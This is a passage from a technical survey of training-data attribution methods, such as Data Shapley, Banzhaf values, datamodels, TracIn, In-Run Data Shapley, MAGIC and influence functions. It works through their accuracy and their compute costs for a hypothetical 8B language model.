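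Changing many examples at once produces a larger effect for the same noise. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on random subsets and compared the variance between seeds with the variance between subsets. The median ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset. For the two language models, the choice of subset mattered more than the seed, so even one run per subset gives useful information.

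### Data Shapley

Leave-one-out effects also miss redundancy between training examples, just as removing one part of a prompt at a time misses redundancy within the prompt. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, therefore proposed Data Shapley, which gives each training example its Shapley value. The value function v(S) is the score of a model trained only on the subset S, usually its accuracy on a test set.

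The truncated Monte Carlo estimator is permutation sampling with an early stop. It first trains a model on all the data and resamples the test set to set a tolerance based on how much the accuracy varies by chance. It then adds examples in a random order, training a new model after each addition. Once the accuracy is within the tolerance of the full model's, it stops training and gives every remaining example in that order a contribution of 0.

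Stopping early saves more compute than the number of skipped runs suggests, because the skipped runs use the most data. If accuracy levels off after a quarter of the examples, the runs up to that point take only a sixteenth of the compute needed for the full sequence. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests, stopping at a quarter gave rankings that had a correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated ones. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives the tolerance as a bound on the bias, which assumes that the score stays level after the cutoff. That assumption is reasonable for average accuracy, but less so for the probability of a single answer, which can match the full model's early on by luck and change again when a relevant document is added.

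In the running example, one full order takes a million training runs of half the usual length on average, or 8.5 million chip-hours. Stopping a quarter of the way through reduces this to about 530,000 chip-hours, or 61 chip-years, per order, and the estimate requires many orders.

Ghorbani and Zou worked at a very different scale, computing Shapley values for 3,000 emails used to train a naive Bayes spam filter, 1,000 patients for a logistic regression, and 1,000 images for a network with a single convolutional layer. When they mislabelled some examples, inspecting those with the lowest Shapley values first found the errors sooner than using leave-one-out scores. In another test, they trained the top layer of an image classifier on 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a web search. Dropping the pictures with negative values and reweighting the rest raised accuracy on expert photographs from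 29.6% to 37.8%.

Their second estimator, Gradient Shapley, replaces the separate training runs with a single pass. It takes one gradient step per example and credits the example with the resulting change in accuracy. In the running example, an order then takes about 28 chip-hours, 17 for training and 11 for scoring one query a million times, if updating the weights after every example doesn't slow the chip down. The scores had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with those from truncated Monte Carlo for logistic regression on 1,000 synthetic examples, but only 0.62 for the convolutional network on real images.

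### Using every run for every example

Data Shapley uses each training run for at most two scores. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, use every run for all of them by switching to the Banzhaf value, which gives all subsets equal weight. Each subset includes every example with probability 1/2, and the score of example i is

(average v of the runs that included i) − (average v of the runs that did not).

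If v lies between 0 and 1, on the order of (1/ε²) log(n/δ) training runs are enough to estimate all n scores to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The number of runs therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

If v again has a standard deviation of 0.1, 1,600 runs give each of the million examples a score with a standard error of 0.005, the same precision that 1,600 runs gave for one document earlier. The runs use half the data, so they take 13,600 chip-hours in total. In practice, the variation between subsets adds to the noise between seeds. At the ratio Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2, the same precision takes about 3.6 times as many runs. A harder problem is that 2.3% of a million useless examples, or 23,000, would score more than two standard errors above zero by chance. This many runs can identify a few documents with large effects, but can't rank the rest.

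Wang and Jia scored CIFAR-10 images five times with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. They also proved that, among all scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest worst-case error in v before two examples swap ranks.

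Banzhaf values give a more stable ranking than Shapley values, but it isn't always more useful. When Wang and Jia searched for mislabelled examples in CIFAR-10, Banzhaf values had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.22, compared with 0.15 for Shapley values. On a fraud dataset, Shapley values scored higher, 0.65 to 0.47. Banzhaf values also describe an example's effect in a training set of about half the size, which contains fewer duplicates of it. The effect of deleting a document from the full set may be different.

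Comparing two averages treats the effects of all the other examples as noise. *Datamodels* removes much of that noise by estimating all the effects together. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, follow the procedure that ContextCite later applied to prompts. They train a model on each of many random subsets of the same size and record its output on every query. For each query, they then fit a LASSO regression on which examples each subset contained, and its coefficients are the scores. The output was the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and for 21,404 satellite images from a dataset called FMoW. They trained nearly four million networks:

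| Share of the data in each subset | CIFAR-10 models | FMoW models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | None |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

This was possible because one half-size CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds on an A100 chip. All 300,000 took about 1,400 chip-hours, or a little over a week on a machine with eight chips. In the running example, 300,000 half-size runs would take 2.6 million chip-hours, or about 290 chip-years. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty λ predicted new subsets better than 300,000 models without a penalty. Even 10,000 runs would take 85,000 chip-hours in the running example, and they might not be enough because there are 20 times as many training examples to score.

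The fitted formulas also predicted the effects of removals that were not in the regression data. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen training images, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the prediction. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on FMoW. They also used the scores to look for the smallest removal that would make the model misclassify an image. Removing 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the data, was enough for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images they sampled, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth.

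### The linear datamodeling score

On new random subsets, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. That figure pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others regardless of the training data. A test of attribution has to check whether the scores for each individual query predict which training sets raise or lower the output.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this. It has become the standard measure of accuracy for training-data attribution since its introduction in 2023 alongside TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients. Let τᵢ be the score that some method gives example i for query q. The method's prediction for a subset S is the sum of the scores in it,

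g(S) = Σ τᵢ, over all i in S.

Let F(S) be the query's output after training on S, averaged over seeds. For m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ,

LDS(q) = ρ( [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)], [F(S₁), …, F(Sₘ)] ),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. The reported figure is usually the average over many queries. If four subsets rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by prediction and 1, 3, 2, 4 by actual output, the LDS is 0.8. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so a high LDS doesn't show that the predicted effects have the right size.

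The LDS takes far fewer runs than fitting a datamodel because the runs only check the scores rather than produce them. In the running example, 500 half-size subsets with one run each take about 4,300 chip-hours, and the same runs can test any number of methods and queries. Averaging over five seeds per subset, a common choice, raises this to 21,000 chip-hours. With fewer seeds, noise in the measured outputs lowers the score even for a perfect method. According to Vary and colleagues, this noise multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is now the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and R is the number of seeds. One run per subset would reduce a correlation of 1 to 0.85 at their ratio for GPT-2, and to 0.48 at their ratio for CIFAR-10.

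### Replacing the model

Some methods avoid retraining by computing Shapley values for a simpler model. The simplest such model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a query by a vote among the K most similar training examples. "Training" it on a subset only means searching that subset. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) showed that computing exact Shapley values for all N training examples of this classifier takes on the order of N log N operations, and tested its algorithms on up to 10 million examples.

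The case K = 1 shows why this is so quick. Let v(S) be 1 if the nearest example in S has the right label, and 0 otherwise. Sort the examples from nearest to farthest and compare two neighbours in the list, i and i + 1. Swapping one for the other matters only if none of the i − 1 nearer examples is present, and the Shapley weights give that event a probability of 1/i. If rᵢ is 1 when example i has the right label and 0 when it doesn't, then

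φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁)/i.

The farthest example scores r_N/N, and one pass back through the list gives the rest. For three examples whose labels are right, wrong and right, the scores are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1 as they should.

To apply this to a language model, an analyst can represent each example by the model's activations. In the running example, one forward pass over the training set takes 5.7 chip-hours, and after that each query needs little more than a sort. *Scalability vs. Utility* (2021) found that such scores, computed on features from a pretrained network, were about as useful in applications as those of existing algorithms and often orders of magnitude faster to compute. The scores measure how much each example would matter if the model looked up similar cases and copied their labels. A document that taught the model a general skill for reading contracts may not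 resemble the prompt, and would then score close to zero.

FreeShap, from *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), stays closer to the real model. It replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression, which predicts a query's output from the labels of the training examples. The kernel is a table containing the dot product of the gradients of every pair of examples, taken at the pretrained parameters. FreeShap computes this table once, then evaluates each subset by solving a regression on the matching rows and columns, so permutation sampling needs no further training.

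The table grows with the square of the number of examples. For a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, computing the dot products between full gradients of an 8B model would take about half an hour on the chip assumed here, though the gradients would fill 160 terabytes. For a million examples, it would take 5,600 chip-hours and produce a trillion entries. The regression also treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their pretrained values. FreeShap therefore estimates each example's value for light fine-tuning, in which the parameters barely move, and can't attribute anything to the pretraining data.

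### Scoring whole data sources

The other way to save compute is to keep the real model and score fewer, larger units. Ghorbani and Zou applied their algorithm unchanged to groups of patients, scoring 22 British health centres that had supplied up to 12,838 records for predicting cancer, and 146 demographic groups in a hospital dataset of 60,000 records. A centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. This may be because age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but the centre's healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age.

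For a language model, the sources could be websites, books, code and contracts. With eight equal sources in the running example, retraining without each one in turn takes about 140 chip-hours, including the run on all the data. Exact Shapley values require all 256 combinations, which take about 2,200 chip-hours, half as much as the LDS test. For many queries, removing an eighth of the data should also have an effect well above the noise between seeds.

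Source scores are useful for decisions about whole sources, such as whether to renew a licence for a collection of contracts. They don't identify which document led to an answer, and a source's score can be close to zero because the effects of its helpful and harmful documents cancel out. An analyst can split an important source into smaller parts and repeat the measurement, but each part will have a smaller effect, so measuring it will take more random seeds.

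### Using smaller models

A third option is to retrain a smaller model and assume that the data affects the large one in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption on language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten different datasets, such as Wikipedia or web text selected for a particular task, and measured the loss on six test sets. For each test set, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the 760M model a low loss.

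The losses of a 57M model correlated strongly with those of the 760M model, although training it took 175 times less compute. This held even on tasks where the small model did no better than guessing, because its loss still changed with the training data. The 40M model, trained with 370 times less compute, predicted the large model's losses poorly on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Losses on individual questions also matched less well on SQuAD than on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings.

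Attributing outputs to ten very different datasets is an easier test than attributing them to a million similar documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to single examples only on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on small networks and used them to predict the outputs of the largest. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with networks up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the networks were smaller still. The small loss is encouraging, but an LDS of 0.21 is already low, and a more accurate method might lose more when scores from a small network are applied to a larger one.

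A third experiment used small language models to choose training data for the 760M model. The chosen data beat random data at every size tested, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large model's compute. Small models therefore seem more reliable for comparing broad mixtures of data than for choosing individual documents.

The running example would also save less than a factor of 175. The 57M model had 13 times fewer parameters and trained on about 13 times less data, but someone scoring a million given examples has to train on those examples. Replacing the 8B model with a 600M one would reduce the 500 half-size runs from 4,300 chip-hours to about 320. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test models as large as 8 billion parameters, so an analyst would have to check how well the two models match by training both on a few of the same subsets. Twenty half-size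 runs of the 8B model would take 170 chip-hours and be enough to reveal a serious mismatch, but not to measure a modest one.

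## Attributing along a single training run

Retraining without a document shows what the model would have been like had it never seen that document. The original run also contains information about the document's influence, because every update changed the parameters in a known way. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which credits each training example with the change in the query's loss during the updates that used it.

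Suppose one step of plain gradient descent uses the example z. With learning rate η, the step subtracts η g_z from the parameters, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. If g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query, the first-order estimate is

change in the query's loss ≈ g_q · (−η g_z) = −η (g_q · g_z).

The step lowers the query's loss when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. TracIn's score for z is the sum of η (g_q · g_z) over all the steps that used z, with both gradients computed at that step's parameters. A batch of b examples moves the parameters by their average gradient, so each example's term is divided by b. The scores of all the examples add up to roughly the total fall in the query's loss since training began. Garima and colleagues compared the estimated change in loss at each step with the real one for a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters,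 and found a correlation of 0.978.

Few people can compute both gradients at every step, so in practice TracIn uses k saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ:

score(z) = Σ ηᵢ g_q(θᵢ) · g_z(θᵢ).

Here is the calculation for a model with two parameters, two checkpoints and two training examples, A and B.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 | |
| Query's gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | |
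| A's gradient | (2, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) | |
| B's gradient | (1, −1) | (1, 0.5) | |
| A's score | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.05 × (−0.2) = −0.01 | 0.39 |
| B's score | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 | −0.025 |

A helped with the query and B slightly hurt. The second checkpoint alone would suggest the opposite.

Computing the gradients at each checkpoint takes one pass over the training data. In the running example, each pass takes 17 chip-hours, so three checkpoints take 51. Each checkpoint takes up only 16 GB. The script can discard each training gradient after multiplying it by the query's gradient, and one pass can score several queries. A later query needs another 51 chip-hours unless the analyst has kept compressed gradients. Computing gradients over a model's full training set at a single checkpoint takes about as much compute as the original training run.

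### Using fewer checkpoints, layers and numbers

With one checkpoint, usually the finished model, TracIn becomes a plain gradient similarity called GradDot. This saves the most compute but ignores whatever the model learned early. On the digit classifier, a checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. On an image classifier, scores from epoch 30 identified more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from epoch 150 identified more of the mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

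The problem is worse for language models that are trained on each document only once. The document was used in a single update, which may be far from any checkpoint. The score then describes the effect the document would have had if the model had been trained on it at the checkpoints.

GradDot and TracIn also favor examples with large gradients. Garima and colleagues noticed that misclassified examples appeared at the top or bottom of the list for many unrelated queries, and filtered them out. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also describes this overestimate of outliers' influence. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, known as GradCos, which removes this effect. But the cosine does not account for the fact that examples with large gradients move the parameters further under plain gradient descent.

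Using only the last layer's gradients avoids the backward pass through the rest of the network, which cuts a pass over the data from 17 chip-hours to about 6. Garima and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels. They ranked the images by each image's effect on its own loss, and the first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Success on this test depends mostly on finding large gradients, so it is weak evidence that the method can trace a query to its sources. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that examples can have large effects of opposite sign in the last layer, and that the choice of layers can distort the scores.

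Random projection instead multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, reducing it to d numbers. The dot product of two projected gradients equals that of the originals on average, with a typical error of 1/√d times the product of the original gradients' norms. With d = 4,096, the error in the cosine is about 0.016, and a million gradients take 8 GB per checkpoint instead of 16 petabytes. This is accurate enough to find documents strongly aligned with the query, but most documents have a cosine close to zero, so their ranking will be largely noise.

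### What the sum leaves out

Even computing every gradient in full at every step would not give the leave-one-out effect, because later steps change the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a model has one parameter, a loss with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. When an example shifts the parameter, each later step multiplies that shift by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. After ten steps, only 11% of the shift remains, but the example's TracIn score is not reduced.

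Garima and colleagues see an advantage in this. TracIn can credit every copy of a repeated document, even if deleting one copy would change nothing. The Shapley value does the same for repeated sentences in a prompt.

TracIn also assumes plain gradient steps, but developers train most language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose an example's gradient is (1, 0.01) and the query's is (0.1, −1). Their dot product is 0.09, so TracIn scores the example as helpful. If 1 and 0.01 are also the typical gradient sizes for the two parameters, AdamW rescales the example's step to about (1, 1). The dot product is then −0.9, so the step raises the query's loss.

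The running averages also carry part of each gradient into later updates, so the order of the batches matters, as *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) notes. The checkpoint formula now seems to need changes for some other optimizers, though Garima and colleagues expected it to stay the same.

### A Shapley value for every update

Wang and colleagues justify the sum of gradient products differently in their method, In-Run Data Shapley. They define a value function for each update instead of retraining on subsets of the data. For a given update, v(S) is how much the query's loss would fall if the update used only the examples in S, starting from the parameters the run had reached. They then add up each example's Shapley values over the run.

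To first order, v(S) is a plain sum of η (g_q · g_z) over the examples in S. Nothing interacts, so each example's Shapley value is its own term, and the method gives the same scores as TracIn computed at every step. The second-order version includes interactions within a batch:

φ_z ≈ η g_q · g_z − ½ η² g_zᵀ H G,

where H is the Hessian of the query's loss and G is the sum of the batch's gradients (η here includes the division by batch size). The ½ arises because each pair of examples splits its interaction equally.

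Suppose the query's loss is ½θ², θ is 1, and a batch contains two identical examples with a gradient of 1. With η = 0.5, the update moves θ to 0 and the loss falls by 0.5. The first-order values are 0.5 each, so they sum to 1, twice the actual fall. The second-order term subtracts ½ × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 from each, leaving two values of 0.25 that sum to the correct 0.5. Copies in different batches don't share credit this way, because each update has its own value function.

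On GPT-2, the first-order estimate of an update's effect was generally within 10% of the true change in loss, and the second-order estimate within 4%. These figures are for single updates, so they don't measure how well the scores predict the result of leaving an example out of training.

### Gradient products without gradients

What makes this feasible during training is an identity that gives the product of two gradients without building either one. For a layer y = Wx and a single token, the weight gradient is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Its entry in row j and column k is δⱼxₖ. For two examples, the product of the gradients is therefore

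Σⱼ Σₖ (δⱼxₖ)(δ′ⱼx′ₖ) = (δ · δ′)(x · x′).

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two dot products between vectors of 4,096 numbers replace one between vectors of 16.8 million. Ordinary backpropagation already computes the layer's input x and the gradient δ at its output for every example in the batch.

A text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so for two texts the identity becomes

Σₜ Σₛ (δₜ · δ′ₛ)(xₜ · x′ₛ),

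where t runs over the tokens of one text and s over those of the other. The work grows with the product of the two lengths, and for long texts it takes less time to build the gradients. With one query and texts of equal length, the operation counts for this layer are the same at 2,048 tokens. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a software library that chooses the faster route for each layer. On a model with 410 million parameters, always building the gradients took 16% to 50% longer than this choice for texts of 32 to 512 tokens. Never building them took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

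In-Run Data Shapley adds the query to each training batch, runs one backward pass, computes the gradient products used to score each training example, and leaves the query out of the parameter update. On an A100 chip, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 at almost normal speed with first-order scoring and at about half speed with second-order scoring. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

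The overhead grows with the number of queries if each is scored separately. In the running example, the token-pair products for one 1,000-token query add about 11% to the operations in training, so scoring ten queries would roughly double the length of the run. If one combined score is enough, the script can build the summed gradient of all the queries once per update. Multiplying by that gradient adds about a third to the operations in training, regardless of the number of queries.

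Wang and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, with the copyrighted parts removed. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values when measured against the Pile's validation set. When they removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The values come from an earlier run, so this saves compute only for someone who was going to train more than once.

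The effect of a text also changed during training. For a mathematical query, general web pages helped during the first few updates, then hurt, and then hardly mattered. Analyzing only the final model would not reveal these changes.

In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite three training texts, then used each rewrite as a query and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 texts. With their gradient-based method, the original's average rank was 32 when the rewrite was a heavy paraphrase and 142 when it was a new text on a similar topic. With BM25, which measures shared words, the average ranks were 1.6 and 20,917. Wang and colleagues argue from this that copyright owners may deserve payment even when the output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks suggest that gradients pick up more than shared wording, but they are a poor basis for setting payments because a text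 can rank 142nd out of 320,000 and still have a negligible effect on the output.

In-Run Data Shapley can only score queries that the developer chose before training. If a tenant disputes the model's answer a year later, a developer with a complete training log could rerun the training with that query in every batch, but this would take at least as much compute as the original run. The developer could instead compute the products at saved checkpoints, as TracIn does. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) avoids the problem by calculating a vector for each training example that doesn't depend on the query and accounts for later updates. A new query then needs only its own gradient, computed on the final model.

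The optimizer is still a problem. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW but scored the updates as if they were plain gradient steps, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method doesn't extend directly to Adam.

### Following a change to the end of training

Predicting what would happen without an example means following its effect through every later step. If the run used z at step s, leaving it out would shift the parameters by η g_z. Each later step t multiplies a small shift by I − ηₜHₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of that batch's loss and I is the identity matrix. For a run of T steps, the estimated rise in the query's final loss is

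ηₛ g_q(θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) g_z(θₛ).

In the one-parameter example, every factor was 0.8. The calculation can start from the query's gradient at the end of training and work backwards, with one Hessian-vector product per step. At each step, the dot product of the current vector with the gradient of each example in the batch gives that example's score, so one backward sweep scores all million examples.

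The sweep needs the state of the model at every step, in reverse order. With batches of 500, the running example has 2,000 updates. Storing the parameters and both running averages in 32-bit precision takes 96 GB per update, or 192 terabytes in total. *MAGIC* uses REPLAY, an algorithm that saves only some checkpoints and rebuilds each state it needs by rerunning training from the last checkpoint before it (*GUILD*, 2026). Saving every 45th state and holding up to 45 rebuilt ones at a time would require under 9 terabytes of storage and one extra training run.

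MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and differentiates the model's output on a query with respect to those weights, working through the whole training run and the real optimizer. The resulting list of derivatives is called a metagradient. Adding up the entries for any set of examples predicts the effect of removing that set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes these predictions as nearly perfect in earlier tests.

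Each query needs its own backward sweep, so MAGIC would take roughly 50 to 70 chip-hours for one query in the running example. MAGIC makes sense for a few queries and many documents, but for one disputed document an exact rerun takes only 17 chip-hours. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the weights have predictable effects. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) modified training to meet this requirement and computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

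SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), saves compute by dividing the run into a few segments. Within each segment it treats the gradients and the curvature as stationary and independent, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) puts it. For a segment of K steps, the repeated multiplication then has a simple form. In a direction with curvature σ, the product of the two gradients gets a weight of

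[1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ] / σ.

When ηKσ is small, SOURCE's weight for a direction with curvature σ is close to ηK, the sum of the learning rates over K steps, which is also TracIn's weight. When ηKσ is large, the weight is close to 1/σ, which influence functions use. For 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 gets a weight of 1. A direction with curvature 0.001 gets 9.95, whereas an influence function would give it 1,000, the weight it would have if training had continued to convergence. SOURCE was most useful for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

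### Matching the optimizer

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the step-by-step calculation to AdamW. Its method, AdamW-influence, splits a shift into three parts, one for the parameters and one for each of AdamW's two running averages, and updates all three at every step. This takes about three times the memory and compute of the version for plain gradient steps.

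The method approximates the Hessian using the batch's gradients, and its main matrix has 3p² entries for p parameters. This matrix becomes too big for larger models, so Deng and colleagues keep only a random selection of parameters, called a mask, and average the scores over ten masks. Random projection would not work here because it mixes the parameters together, while AdamW scales each one separately.

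The scores were tested by rerunning the training with one example left out of the update that used it and everything else unchanged, including the random choices. This measures the example's effect on that specific run, without the noise from varying the seed. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient steps | AdamW-influence |
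|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Training the digit classifier with plain gradient steps instead reversed the order. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the plain version had a correlation of 0.707, while AdamW-influence had 0.047. The correlation therefore depends on whether the formula matches the optimizer.

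Deng and colleagues divide the error into three parts. The first comes from formulas that don't match the real training setup, above all the optimizer. The second comes from the first-order approximation. The third, which is small, comes from rounding and other hardware effects. Once the formulas match the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error is in the first-order estimate of how the final parameters change. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example's update and the end of training.

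Run length can have a large effect. In one GPT-2 setting with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the training data raised the number of updates from 48 to 96 and cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. The running example has 2,000 updates, so scores for documents from early in the run could be poor unless the learning rate is very low. Deng and colleagues derive a formula for identifying the examples with the largest errors, which requires one more Hessian-vector product per step. The formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error, but they tested it only on small digit classifiers.

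Their practical advice is mostly for people choosing training data. They recommend scoring candidates during training by their effect a few steps ahead, and looking further ahead when the learning rate is low. The best horizon on the digit classifier was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the available examples and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on a question-answering test. Perplexity was 2.15 with examples chosen using TracIn, 1.96 using AdamW-influence over a completed run, and 1.89 using AdamW-influence with a two-step horizon. Someone explaining a finished model's answer can't shorten the horizon this way, but can put more trust in the scores of examples used near the end of training.

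### A test against leave-one-out replays

Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same runs in September 2026. They trained each model for 16 AdamW updates on 512 sequences of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. Then they replayed the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time, and measured the loss on 64 queries. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured changes in loss, and the time to score all 64 queries on one B200 chip, excluding training. EK-FAC approximates the curvature used in influence functions, and TrackStar compares compressed gradients of the finished model.

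| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 in 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 in 1,265 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 in 846 s | 0.275 in 28,026 s | Out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 numbers per layer | 0.762 in 28 s | 0.639 in 103 s | 0.633 in 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 numbers per layer | 0.680 in 10 s | 0.526 in 51 s | 0.437 in 73 s |
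| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 in 17 s | 0.434 in 447 s | 0.402 in 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.699 in 15 s | 0.420 in 50 s | 0.303 in 126 s |
| TrackStar | 0.523 in 34 s | 0.332 in 289 s | 0.374 in 368 s |

The gap between 0.845 and 0.833 is too small to mean much because the comparison used one training run and 50 removed sequences. The results for the masked versions are more useful. With 8,192 numbers per layer, AdamW-influence had by far the highest correlation on the two larger models and took less than three minutes. Three of the five people who wrote dattri-LLM also developed AdamW-influence, so an independent test would be welcome.

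For GPT-2, replaying the run 512 times, leaving out a different sequence each time, would be a serious alternative to MAGIC. The replays take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations in total, or one minute at the speed assumed in the running example, though the 32-bit precision used in this test would make them several times slower. Replaying becomes less competitive with more data, because the number of replays grows with the number of examples and each replay also gets longer.

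The running example has about 7,800 times as many training tokens as this test. If the time for OLMo-3-7B grew in proportion, AdamW-influence with 8,192 numbers per layer would take about 370 chip-hours for the 64 queries, or 22 times as long as the training run. The running example also has 2,000 updates instead of 16, so the correlation would probably be well below 0.633.

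## Computing influence functions on a large model

Influence functions need only the finished model and its training data, and they avoid differentiating through the training run. They assume that the model's parameters exactly minimize its training loss, and estimate how those parameters would change if one training example counted for slightly less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

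### From one example's weight to a score

Suppose the parameters θ minimise the average loss on n training examples, so the average gradient is zero. Now give the example z a little extra weight ε, which changes the training objective to

(average loss) + ε · (loss on z).

The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the total gradient is zero again. The average gradient has changed by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, and z contributes ε g_z. Therefore

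HΔ + ε g_z ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_z.

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the query's loss:

influence of z on q = (1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

A positive score means that removing z would raise the query's loss, so z helped. Without H⁻¹, the formula would rank examples by the plain gradient product, as GradDot does. The inverse Hessian divides each direction's contribution by the curvature of the loss in that direction. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the other examples barely constrain the parameters, so removing one example can change them a lot.

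A model with one parameter, θ, shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. Its training data are 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimated shift in θ from removing the 6 is (1/3) × (−3) = −1. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the actual shift is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5.

The gap arises because the formula follows a straight line. With extra weight ε on the 6, the minimum is at 3 + 3ε/(1 + ε). The slope of this curve is 3 at ε = 0 and 6.75 at ε = −1/3, which removes the 6, but the formula uses a slope of 3 throughout. Removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature, which falls from 1 to 2/3. Dividing −1 by 2/3 gives exactly −1.5.

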